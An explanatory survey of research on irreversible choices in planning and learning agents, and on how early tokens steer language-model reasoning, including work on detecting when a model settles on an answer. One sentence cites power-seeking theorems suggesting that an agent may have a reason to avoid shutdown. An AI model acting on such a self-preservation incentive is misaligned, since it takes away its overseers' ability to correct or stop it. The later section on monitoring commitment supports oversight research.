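Many planning programs ignore uncertainty in a different way. They assume each action will have a particular outcome, make a plan on that basis, and plan again if something else happens. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program of this type that won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004. The program removed the probabilities from the problem and passed the result to FF, an existing planner for problems without chance. Most of the other entrants reasoned explicitly about the probabilities.

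The method works when unexpected outcomes do little damage. In one competition task, a robot stacking blocks sometimes drops one on the table, and the program replans from there. FF-Replan did very well on such tasks, partly because ignoring chance made it fast enough to handle large problems.

*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) analysed when this approach loses information it needs. Its simplest example, which *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (treszkai, 2018) explains in plain terms, is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. The person can instead climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

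The version of FF-Replan that won in 2004 keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. Climbing down succeeds 60% of the time, so the planner ignores the possibility of a fall and chooses climbing down as the shortest plan. A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action that the planner may choose. This version includes the fall, but the planner can avoid it by choosing "climb down safely" instead. Both versions would replan after an unexpected result, but replanning cannot help after a fatal fall.

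A third method gives each outcome a penalty of −log p, where p is its probability, so less likely outcomes get larger penalties. Calling for help then has a penalty of 0 and climbing has a penalty of about 0.51, so the planner calls for help. But this method chooses the action with the most likely single route to the goal, which may not be the action most likely to succeed. Suppose one action reaches the goal by a single route with probability 0.5, and another by any of three routes with probability 0.3 each. The planner chooses the first action, although the second succeeds 90% of the time.

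According to Little and Thiebaux, replanning can do worse than proper probabilistic planning only when the agent can avoid a dead end by choosing a different action. There must be two actions that could both lead to the goal, with one more likely than the other to end in the dead end. If every action carries the same risk, careful planning can't help. If the dangerous action could never lead to the goal, even a planner that ignores probabilities has no reason to take it.

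The competition results mostly fit this analysis. In 2004 both versions of FF-Replan failed most attempts at the tasks where actions could lead to dead ends, although the later version was the only planner that succeeded at all on one of them, a block-stacking task in which blocks can explode. On the 2006 problems, which Yoon and colleagues ran afterwards, the later version performed best in three of the five tasks with dead ends. They found that the exploding-block problems had become much easier, and that many of the driving problems with flat tyres didn't need a careful choice of route. On the others, it seemed to have succeeded by luck. A planner can therefore score well on a benchmark that contains dead ends without being able to avoid them.

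### Putting a price on a dead end

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines P\*(s) as the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s under any policy, which is 0 at a dead end. The usual model for goal-reaching problems assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, which rules out dead ends. If they exist anyway, the standard algorithm never finishes, because its estimate of the cost of reaching the goal from a dead end keeps growing.

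Some search methods keep raising the estimated cost of a dead end until every good plan avoids it. This is useful when the agent can avoid every dead end from its starting position. But Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) point out in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that unavoidable dead ends are common, for example when actions can fail or resources can run out. The agent then has to decide how much extra cost to accept for a lower risk of reaching one.

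Kolobov and colleagues give the example of getting to a concert in another city on the same day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Suppose the jet costs $10,000 and never fails, the cheap flight costs $200 and fails 30% of the time, and missing the concert wastes a $300 ticket. The expected cost of the cheap flight is 200 + 0.3 × 300 = $290, so it is the better choice. The jet is worthwhile only if missing the concert would cost more than about $32,700.

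If the agent pays a penalty D at each dead end, a state with a tiny chance of reaching the goal can have a higher expected cost than a state with none, because the agent pays for the attempt and then almost always pays the penalty too. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and pay D whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least D. In the concert example, the agent would stay at home if the cheap flight cost $220, because the expected total would be $310.

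One model of climbers on Mount Everest treats the cost of death as infinite. Every route carries some risk of death, so every route has infinite expected cost, and expected cost can't be used to choose between them. The planner instead maximizes the probability of reaching the summit and uses cost only to break ties. The drawback is that it would accept any finite increase in cost for the smallest reduction in risk. A large enough finite penalty for death leads to the same policy, so the designer has to decide how large the penalty should be, since no algorithm can supply it.

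### Exploring only where return is possible

Unlike these planners, which know the probabilities, an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn them. Many learning algorithms do so by favouring states they have rarely visited. Their guarantees assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe an ergodic world as one where any mistake can eventually be forgiven. The assumption fails for a helicopter learning to fly, because it cannot recover from a crash.

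One proposal is that an agent should explore only while it can still get back, much as skiers avoid a valley that has no lift out. Let s₀ be the home state and T the time when someone calls the agent back. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if some return policy would bring the agent from wherever it is at time T to s₀ with probability at least δ. This probability is an average over chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

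Forbidding every state outside a list of safe ones may not keep an agent safe, because safety can depend on how often the agent visits a state and what it does next. The agent must also know how to get back. If one of two paths leads home and the other is fatal, it has to know which is which.

Averaging over uncertainty can also hide the danger. Suppose a door on the way home either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. A model that averages these cases treats each push as an independent coin toss and predicts that ten pushes will open the door 99.9% of the time, when the agent actually has a 50% chance of being trapped.

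Deciding whether a policy with the required safety level exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition still guarantees the required safety level but rules out some safe policies. In their experiments, which included a simulated exploration of Martian terrain, the method explored better than standard methods that ignored safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a related approach in which a rover starts in an area known to be safe and gradually expands it. This approach gives similar guarantees with less computation.

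The rule is harder to apply to an agent that works for people. Once the agent sends an email, it can't return to a state in which nobody has received it, so a strict return condition would forbid almost every useful message. Someone has to choose a looser definition of home, such as any state in which the user can still complete the task, and the strength of the guarantee depends on that definition.

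### Heaven or Hell

Caution of this type needs some prior knowledge of what is safe. Without it, even a perfect learner can be helpless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing tells the agent which is which:

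```
start --action 1--> Heaven    reward 1 at every later step
start --action 2--> Hell      reward 0 at every later step
```

Trying an action reveals which one was better, but by then the agent can't switch. Over T steps, the wrong choice loses T − 1 in reward compared with the right one. Choosing by coin toss loses half of that on average, and no other strategy has a better guarantee, because a strategy that favors one action does worse if the other is better. In the example at the start, the agent could give up some reward to learn the outcome before acting, but here it can learn the outcome only by taking the irreversible action.

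Some measures of success do not detect this failure. One common measure compares the agent's actions with the best actions available in the states it reached. An agent in Hell scores perfectly, since every action there earns 0. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows their own path. Regret is the difference in total reward, so the regret of an agent in Hell includes everything the mentor earns in Heaven.

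### When an agent can stop asking for help

Asking the mentor solves "Heaven or Hell" with one question. But an agent that always asks never becomes useful on its own, and one that asks too little may be taking a small risk with every decision. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure these risks by multiplying. If μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the probability of surviving all T steps is

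μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

If each of 1,000 decisions carries a 0.1% risk, the agent's chance of surviving them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires cutting the risk to about one in 100,000 per decision.

Many learning algorithms guarantee only that the average loss per step goes to zero. When a mistake can't be undone, the total risk over all steps has to go to zero too. If an agent has a 1/T chance of a fatal mistake at each of T steps, the average risk per step goes to zero as T grows, but the agent's chance of surviving all T steps stays near 37%.

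The first theorem in the 2024 paper shows that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run if the share of decisions it asks the mentor about falls to zero, even though the mentor would certainly avoid the catastrophe. The proof uses an environment with many types of situation. In each type, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other types by asking about one.

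For example, suppose an agent faces a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 types, and any wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. If the agent has asked about almost none of the types, it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. With the shape of risk used in the proof, its average risk is about 1 in 80,000 per decision. Its chance of surviving all million decisions is about four in a million, even though each guess carries little risk.

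In the positive theorem, the agent represents each situation as a point in n dimensions. The theorem assumes that if the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby point, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two points. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. The agent must also know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and that set must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, which has no catastrophes. For some sets, the situations must also not be concentrated too heavily on a few cases.

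Under these assumptions, the agent can keep a weight for each candidate policy and lower the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually picks a policy at random according to these weights and takes the action that policy recommends. It asks the mentor at random times to keep the weights accurate, and also whenever the mentor has not already recommended the chosen action in a similar situation.

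This limits both the number of mistakes and the damage from each one. In one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, a run of a million decisions has about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of about 0.0001, for a total added risk of about 1%. Both this total and the share of decisions on which the agent asks a question go to zero as runs get longer.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states where the agent is never reset. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks the mentor questions again goes to zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind, which Plaut and colleagues trace to two papers from 2019, covered only finitely many states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one of them.

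The main practical obstacle is how slowly the agent becomes independent. Over T decisions, the number of questions it asks grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where n is how many numbers are needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent making a million decisions asks about 3% of the time when n is 1 and about 53% of the time when n is 10. When n is 10, the rate doesn't fall to 1% until 10⁴⁴ decisions, and real situations usually need far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples collected in advance could help a great deal, since their agent starts with no knowledge.

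Some of the assumptions are also hard to meet, since the agent has to see the complete state and measure exactly how similar two situations are. Reliably identifying unfamiliar situations remains an open problem, and a language model may not even detect that an instruction is ambiguous, as the *AgentAbstain* cases with verbs such as "finalize" showed. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor takes a 0.1% risk at every decision, an agent that matches them perfectly has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions.

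### When delay is the irreversible choice

In both papers, the mentor answers before the agent has to act, and the world doesn't change in the meantime. Plaut and colleagues mention a backup driver in an autonomous car, but a driver who needs five seconds to understand the situation may be too late. If the roof in Little and Thiebaux's example were on fire, calling for help would still be safer than climbing down as long as the person had more than a 60% chance of surviving until the ladder was back.

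An opportunity can also disappear while the agent waits. Pindyck's examples are a competitor about to enter the market and a patent about to expire. In the example at the start, suppose the chance to act disappears during the wait with probability w. Waiting is then worth 60(1 − w) − 5, which is more than acting at once is worth as long as w is below about 58%. The threshold is this high because waiting protects the agent from a large loss.

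Harm during the delay changes the answer more quickly. Waiting has a net advantage of 35, so a 10% chance of a permanent loss of 400 outweighs it. The OECD similarly points out that in public policy, both the harm and the money spent preventing it can be impossible to recover. A government that delays pollution controls keeps its money but may lose an ecosystem. An agent that always treats inaction as the safe option would get such cases wrong.

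Questions also take up someone's time, so a question that removes a 0.1% risk of losing $10,000 is worth asking only if that time is worth less than $10. Asking at every step of a long task would waste a person's attention on steps the agent could easily undo, so it makes sense to ask only before actions with large, permanent effects. A preference for keeping options open can also be bad for other people, since theorems on power-seeking suggest that it can give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

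Sometimes the agent can avoid both an irreversible action and a harmful delay. Suppose it notices at night that a stranger may be copying files through an employee's account. Deleting the account could destroy the employee's work, and waiting until morning could let the stranger take everything. Suspending the account stops the copying, and the employee can have it restored the next day.

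## Experiments on how early words steer generated text

A language model can usually correct a wrong word later in its text, so an early mistake seldom rules out a good result. Most experiments on generated text therefore measure whether the model stays on the course set by its early words when it could still change it.

Human readers can also settle too early, as they do with garden-path sentences, which suggest one interpretation and then turn out to need another. The psycholinguist Thomas Bever gave the best-known example in 1970, "The horse raced past the barn fell." This one is easier to work through:

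> While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods.

Most readers first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted. Then they reach "ran", which has no subject, so they have to go back and make "the deer" its subject. The sentence then no longer specifies what the man hunted. A comma after "hunted" would have prevented the misreading.

People don't fully discard their first reading of a garden-path sentence. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) cites a 2006 experiment in which people read such a sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% after reading a version with a disambiguating comma.

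Language models initially give weight to more than one reading of an ambiguous sentence. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) searched two small models for internal features that favour one continuation or the other. Features for both readings were active at once before the deciding word arrived. When asked a question about the sentence afterwards, the models did not reuse those features to answer it. These features explain only part of the models' behaviour.

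In October 2026 Ding tested what happens to the abandoned reading of a garden-path sentence, using 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model read a garden-path sentence followed by the start of an unrelated one, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured how strongly the model favoured "the baby" as the object of "washed", and used matched sentences to rule out effects of the verb or the missing comma. On average, the abandoned reading roughly doubled the odds of the object reading in the second sentence, which is about three quarters of the effect of a first sentence in which the noun really is the object.

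The effect probably occurs because a model computes an internal state for each word as it reads and does not revise that state when later words arrive. Ding replaced the states for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma. Across nine models, this removed about 63% of the effect, and nearly all of it in the two largest. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" removed none of it.

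Explicit corrections have the same weakness. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In a control text, Thursday was the day of a dinner. In eight of the nine models, the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" were 1.8 to 10 times as high after the withdrawn statement as after the control. A model can still answer "Monday", but Ding reasonably concludes that adding a correction is a weaker remedy than removing the wrong text. Coding agents such as Codex normally add a correction.

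### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which one wrong early word spoils the whole answer. The model receives a graph with several arms leading out from a central node, and has to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Here is a small version with the start at 7 and the goal at 8:

```
7 --> 3 --> 9 --> 4
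7 --> 5 --> 1 --> 8
```

The input lists the arrows in shuffled order, followed by the start and the goal. The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. Once the model has written 5, the rest is easy, because only one arrow leads out of each remaining node. The hard part is choosing 5 over 3, which requires tracing the path back from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5 before writing anything. If the model takes the wrong arm by writing 3, no later node can make the answer correct under this scoring rule.

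Standard training doesn't teach the model to trace back. The model learns to predict each token in the answer from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. When it learns to predict 1, it is given 7 and 5, so it only needs to find the arrow that starts at 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

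After the model has learned this shortcut, only the first choice still provides a training signal for learning the backward trace. That signal is poor because the model's prediction improves only when every step of the trace is right. If the trace has five steps and ten possible operations at each, the model has to find one combination out of 100,000.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, including GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The models learned the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers gave the models the first node of a random arm, most followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

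Reversing the target removes the difficulty. If the model has to write 8, 1, 5, 7, every step is a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch learn the task. The models were therefore able to trace the path backward, but the usual order of the answer kept them from learning to do it. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct prefix during training, which forced the model to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't learn even the training examples.

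In the path-star task, the model has never learned which arm is right, so its score at the fork contains no information about the goal, and choosing the most probable token is no better than choosing at random. This differs from the more familiar problem of small errors adding up. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens, but a program that checks the text and backtracks could correct many of those errors, because the model still usually predicts the right next token.

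### What later training changed

Later training methods have solved the task. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examines models trained to predict several future tokens at once and attributes their success to working back from the end node. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports strong results from a related method with the same 200,000 training examples. In its tests on short stories, however, several methods that predict extra tokens became worse at predicting the next token.

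Reasoning models can avoid the problem more simply, by tracing the path backwards in the working they write before answering and then copying it in the right order. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which tests whether models can plan without written steps, does not use reinforcement learning because such training usually lets a model plan in its written text.

Written reasoning can still contain forks. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, turned the path-star graph into arithmetic problems and trained two small models on worked solutions that took the correct branch without explaining why. As training continued, a single attempt became more likely to succeed, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts first rose and then fell. The models had become highly confident in one branch, whether it was right or wrong. Adding a short reason for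 the choice at each fork prevented this decline.

The same study found that the first word can determine how a model reasons. Small versions of DeepSeek's R1 model wrote longer solutions and checked their work more when the researchers made them begin with "Okay". On arithmetic in unusual number bases, such openings raised accuracy by up to 60%. On simple questions about capital cities, an opening such as "To" led to shorter and more accurate answers. The models' usual openings often suited neither kind of question.

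Nguyen and colleagues then had two other small models pick their first token at random from the eight most probable. This recovered much of the lost success over repeated attempts, generally more than making every token more random did. This is a case of settling because the models could still produce the alternative solutions but rarely started them.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

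Before reasoning models became common, chatbots often gave an answer first and then justified it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The questions needed several steps of reasoning, but GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly.

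In one case GPT-4 stated that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, the model correctly answered no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims in this way, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their opening answer.

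The evidence supports that explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers rechecked only false claims, so a model that tended to doubt any claim would also have scored well. Bias could also have affected the accuracy figures, because all the questions in each group had the same correct answer, "yes" for every prime number and "no" for everything else. A model biased towards the opposite answer could look worse than it was.

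Asking the models to think step by step sharply reduced their error rates, to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. Reasoning models now do this by default, so the rates from 2023 are a poor guide to current systems. The mechanism persisted even without an opening "Yes" or "No", however. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures included a false claim that the model could reject when shown it separately.

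In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models on factual questions with short answers, giving them the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers of two or more tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy.

Giving a model the correct first token also gives it a hint, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model already knew the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with equally probable wrong ones of the same answer type. The models continued the correct openings with more confidence. For most of the errors that the hint fixed, the models could also reach the correct answer by reasoning in writing first. But when the researchers searched over possible first characters without using the correct answer, accuracy improved little, because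 the models still preferred their own wrong opening.

### Starting from a wrong beginning

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "alternatively" and try another approach, which suggests they can recover from a bad start. Several research groups tested this by holding the beginning of a solution fixed and letting the model finish it.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) used problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. For each model, the researchers chose ten problems that it solved only some of the time and took one wrong solution to each. They kept the first 15% of each solution's tokens and had the model write 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the models started from scratch, with a drop of 19.88 points for one 14-billion-parameter model.

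The researchers then ran several attempts in parallel and had each periodically share a short summary with the others. This reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's gap from 19.88 to 7.81 points. The model could therefore leave the bad path when shown another approach, although part of the improvement may come from information in the other attempts. With only ten problems per model, the exact figures are uncertain.

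Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, ran a similar test on AIME 2024 and a set of hard science questions. They took the first 15% of correct and incorrect solutions and generated eight continuations from each. Openings from incorrect solutions lowered accuracy by up to 27.5%, and those from correct solutions raised it by up to 20.2%. Adding "wait" or "however" after an incorrect opening, which prompts the model to reconsider without identifying the error, recovered at most 9.2%.

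Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, changed the text more directly. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the stated answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new attempt. In a second version, they also changed any remaining instances of the correct number by 1 or by 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% with the correct text to 28.5% with the altered text for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

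They also built a test called LaBoR, with 53 competition problems that each begin with a wrong first step written by the DeepSeek model. They kept only steps from which that model and a larger version had failed to recover. Most of the eight models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when they saw the question alone, but the largest, Qwen3-235B, showed no drop.

### What the drop in accuracy means

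Liao and colleagues also stopped models after their first step and asked for an answer. When that answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full solution was 40% lower. Some of that difference would exist even if the first step had no influence, because hard problems produce more wrong first steps and more wrong final answers. The difference remained when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, but each group still covered a wide range.

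Comparing different beginnings of a solution to the same problem gives better evidence. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, chose 131 problems that each of five models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They cut each model's own wrong solutions at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of their length, and generated 32 continuations from each cut. Accuracy fell as the wrong beginning grew longer. The original 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an accuracy of 50.3% when it started afresh, 38.3% after 30% of a wrong solution, and 70.3% after 30% of a correct one.

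Even this does not prove that the model is unusually bad at correcting itself. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Half of its beginnings lead to success 75% of the time, and the other half 25% of the time. Three quarters of its failures then come from the weaker beginnings. If researchers pick a beginning from a failed attempt, the expected success rate is

0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 75% = 37.5%.

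This is 12.5 points below the model's normal rate, close to the 12 points that Kim and colleagues measured. More generally, let v be the chance of success after a particular beginning and p its average over all beginnings to the same problem. Beginnings from failed attempts lower the success rate by Var(v)/(1 − p), and those from successful attempts raise it by Var(v)/p, where Var(v) is the variance of v, a measure of how much the beginnings differ in quality.

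The experiments show that the early part of a solution affects the outcome, but they don't show whether the model missed an error it could have found. Having its own errors in the text might also cause a model to make more mistakes in later steps, which would lower accuracy even if the model had no tendency to stick with its first idea.

A drop can still be useful for deciding what to do next. If the original model in Kim and colleagues' experiment could tell that the first 30% of its solution came from a failed attempt, starting again would raise its chance of success from 38.3% to 50.3%. Liao and colleagues tested a practical version of this idea. They generated 64 beginnings, scored them with a separate model, and completed only the best 16. Majority voting over these 16 solutions was about as accurate as voting over all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens. Scoring partial solutions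 can therefore work well on real problems, despite the worst cases that planning theorists have constructed for beam search.

Results from planted text are an unreliable estimate of how much a model's own errors hurt it. The altered conclusions lowered one model's accuracy by 66 points, far more than the models' own mistakes did in the other experiments. But that text was close to a finished solution, and a model could easily copy its number. The drop was also measured from an inflated baseline, the model's accuracy when given correct text that contained most of the solution. Most of the models tested on LaBoR had not written the beginnings they were given, and these caused smaller drops even though the researchers had selected them to be hard to recover from.

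Nearly all of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models from 2025 or earlier. Liao and colleagues could not run the same test on closed models because the interfaces did not let them insert text into the model's reasoning. The result for Qwen3-235B suggests stronger models may recover more often, but one model tested on 53 problems is weak evidence.

### How early is early?

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that most errors arise late. They took correct and incorrect solutions to 500 maths questions and generated 32 continuations from different points in each. Continuing from the first four tokens, a specialized maths model succeeded 85.7% of the time with correct solutions and 86.1% with incorrect ones. The success rates diverged only later. For Llama-3.1-8B, success from correct solutions rose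 from 54.2% at the start to 96.2% after 512 tokens, while success from incorrect ones fell substantially.

The studies measure "early" differently. Ji and colleagues counted tokens, and the first few often restate the problem. The other experiments used a share of the solution or a complete first step. In LaBoR, the first steps averaged 1,355 tokens, more than twice the 512 tokens after which Ji and colleagues found a large difference. Liao and colleagues found that beginnings of 256 tokens were too short to score well.

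The results suggest that the first substantial choice of method matters more than the opening words. Sun and colleagues found that the effect of a beginning became clear after about 15% of a solution and levelled off after about 35%. The strong effect of forcing a model to start with "Okay" is compatible with this because that word changes how the model reasons, whereas Ji and colleagues compared openings that the model had chosen itself and that were usually very similar.

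### Training models to recover

Models can learn to recover from bad beginnings. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could train models on a wrong solution followed by an apology and the right one. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They found problems that a model almost always solved, collected one failed solution to each, and cut it at the point where the model's chance of success was about 50%. The model then practised continuing from that point and received a reward only for a correct final answer. A simpler version cut every failed solution halfway through.

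The table shows how five versions of the model did on the 131 test problems, in per cent:

| Training | No beginning supplied | After 30% of a wrong solution | After 30% of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Same easy problems, from the start | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Wrong beginnings, cut at 50% success | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
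| Wrong beginnings, cut halfway | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

Training on medium-difficulty problems improved the model's general accuracy but made it more vulnerable to a wrong beginning. Training on wrong beginnings made it much less vulnerable, so the ability to recover seems partly separate from general accuracy. However, this training also made the model benefit less from a correct beginning, which suggests that it became more likely to abandon correct reasoning. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests without supplied beginnings still rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model, and only on mathematics.

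Sun and colleagues tried to train a model to write better beginnings for its solutions. They rewarded it according to how often several continuations of the same beginning succeeded, and updated it only on the beginning. Several continuations give a better estimate of how likely a beginning is to lead to success than a single attempt does. On one competition, accuracy was up to 18% higher than with standard methods.

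Developers can apply the same principle to safety by training a model to stop and retract an unsafe answer it has started to write. This helps if the rest of the answer would have done the harm, but not if the opening was an irreversible command that an agent's software has already carried out.

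## Measuring when a model settles on an answer or a course

Monitoring software could interrupt a model before a bad start does damage, but it would have to recognize when the model has stopped considering alternatives. The model's text is an unreliable sign of this, because a model may write "let me double-check" long after its answer has become fixed, or state an answer and drop it a sentence later. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs, mostly by observing runs in which they haven't inserted a bad start themselves.

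Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give an exact definition for questions with two possible answers. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in a five-line form ending in "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token before the verdict, the researchers computed how probable each verdict would be as the next piece of text. They compared the two with

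δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the probability shared between the two verdicts, and a δ of −2 means the same for "no". The commitment point is the first token at which δ is at least 2 in the direction of the eventual verdict and after which its sign never changes.

Suppose δ takes the values +3, −4, −3, +1, +3 and +5, and the model then writes "yes". The commitment point is the fifth value. The first value favours "yes" just as strongly, but it doesn't count because the preference reverses at the next value.

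In four versions of the task, the model committed to its verdict an average of 17 to 31 tokens before stating it. A stricter response format reduced this gap to between 3.5 and 14 tokens, so the gap depends heavily on how the response is laid out. Commitment also had little to do with whether the verdict was correct. In a version that asked which of two sums was larger, the model gave ten wrong verdicts and had committed to eight of them in advance.

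### Why hindsight matters

This definition can only be applied after the run ends, because it depends on the final verdict and the absence of later reversals. In the example above, an observer who saw −4 followed by −3 during the run would conclude that the model had settled on "no".

Zhang and colleagues tested a simple rule that treats the model as committed once δ reaches 2 in either direction and the last three available values agree. On the even-or-odd tasks, the rule predicted the model's verdict in only 51% to 52% of runs. In the basic version, it fired at about the start of the model's output, about 43 tokens before the verdict. The model had not yet added any numbers, so its early preference was a guess. On the comparison task, where the preference reversed less often, the rule was right 95% of the time.

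Tuned rules did better, predicting 90% to 100% of verdicts on new runs with the stricter form, although each test used fewer than 30 runs. Three of the four rules gave no prediction until the model was at least 65% of the way to its verdict. An observer can tell how far along the model is in a five-line form, but not in a task of unknown length.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence, made the model answer, and located the sentence that raised its confidence most. They then trained a small classifier to recognize from a model's internal activity when it had reached its final answer. The classifier was trained on one mathematics test, and across four tests it detected a final answer too early in 0% to 21% of runs, depending on the model and the test. It is therefore possible to detect settling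 during a run, but not yet reliably enough to trust every detection. They did not test agents that use tools.

Gemma 4 usually reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b needed 43% to 68%. The task also affects when a model settles. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that in written arithmetic, stable commitment came near the end. The models could sometimes give the correct answer when asked at the start, but later reasoning often unsettled it. A model may therefore give an answer early without having settled on it. Forcing it to answer may also push it towards a choice it would otherwise have left open.

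### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, predict whether a model's final answer will be wrong using only the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens. They don't need forced answers or access to the model's internals. They compute several signs of uncertainty over the first 128 tokens of a solution, such as how close the two most probable tokens were in probability. A simple classifier then makes the prediction from these signs. They repeat this for longer beginnings, up to 2,048 tokens, and for the whole solution.

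The classifier sometimes predicts failure best from the first part of a solution, such as the first 512 tokens, and does worse when given the rest, even though more text should help. Thoria and colleagues call the length at which prediction is best the commitment point. They interpret this pattern as committed failure, in which the model commits to a wrong path early and the later tokens add only noise. When the classifier predicts failure best from the whole solution, they call the pattern persistent uncertainty, because the model seems never to settle on a path.

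The researchers classified 14 of 23 combinations of a model and a question set as committed and the other nine as persistently uncertain. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23, including all 14 committed cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a combination counts as committed when some beginning of a solution predicted failure better than the whole solution did, and the test then counts that same advantage as a success. Choosing the best of several beginnings also tends to produce an advantage by chance. In at least nine of the 14 cases, the confidence interval for the advantage included zero, and the pooled advantage was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

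The commitment point in this study also describes a collection of solutions as a whole, so a peak at 512 tokens does not mean that any particular solution went wrong there.

The distinction still helps to explain when majority voting fails. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is selected. If the right answer appears 40% of the time and six wrong answers appear 10% of the time each, voting will usually select the right one. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, voting will almost always select that answer. The level of agreement can't be used to detect the error, because it is just as high on a question that the model gets right 90% of the time.

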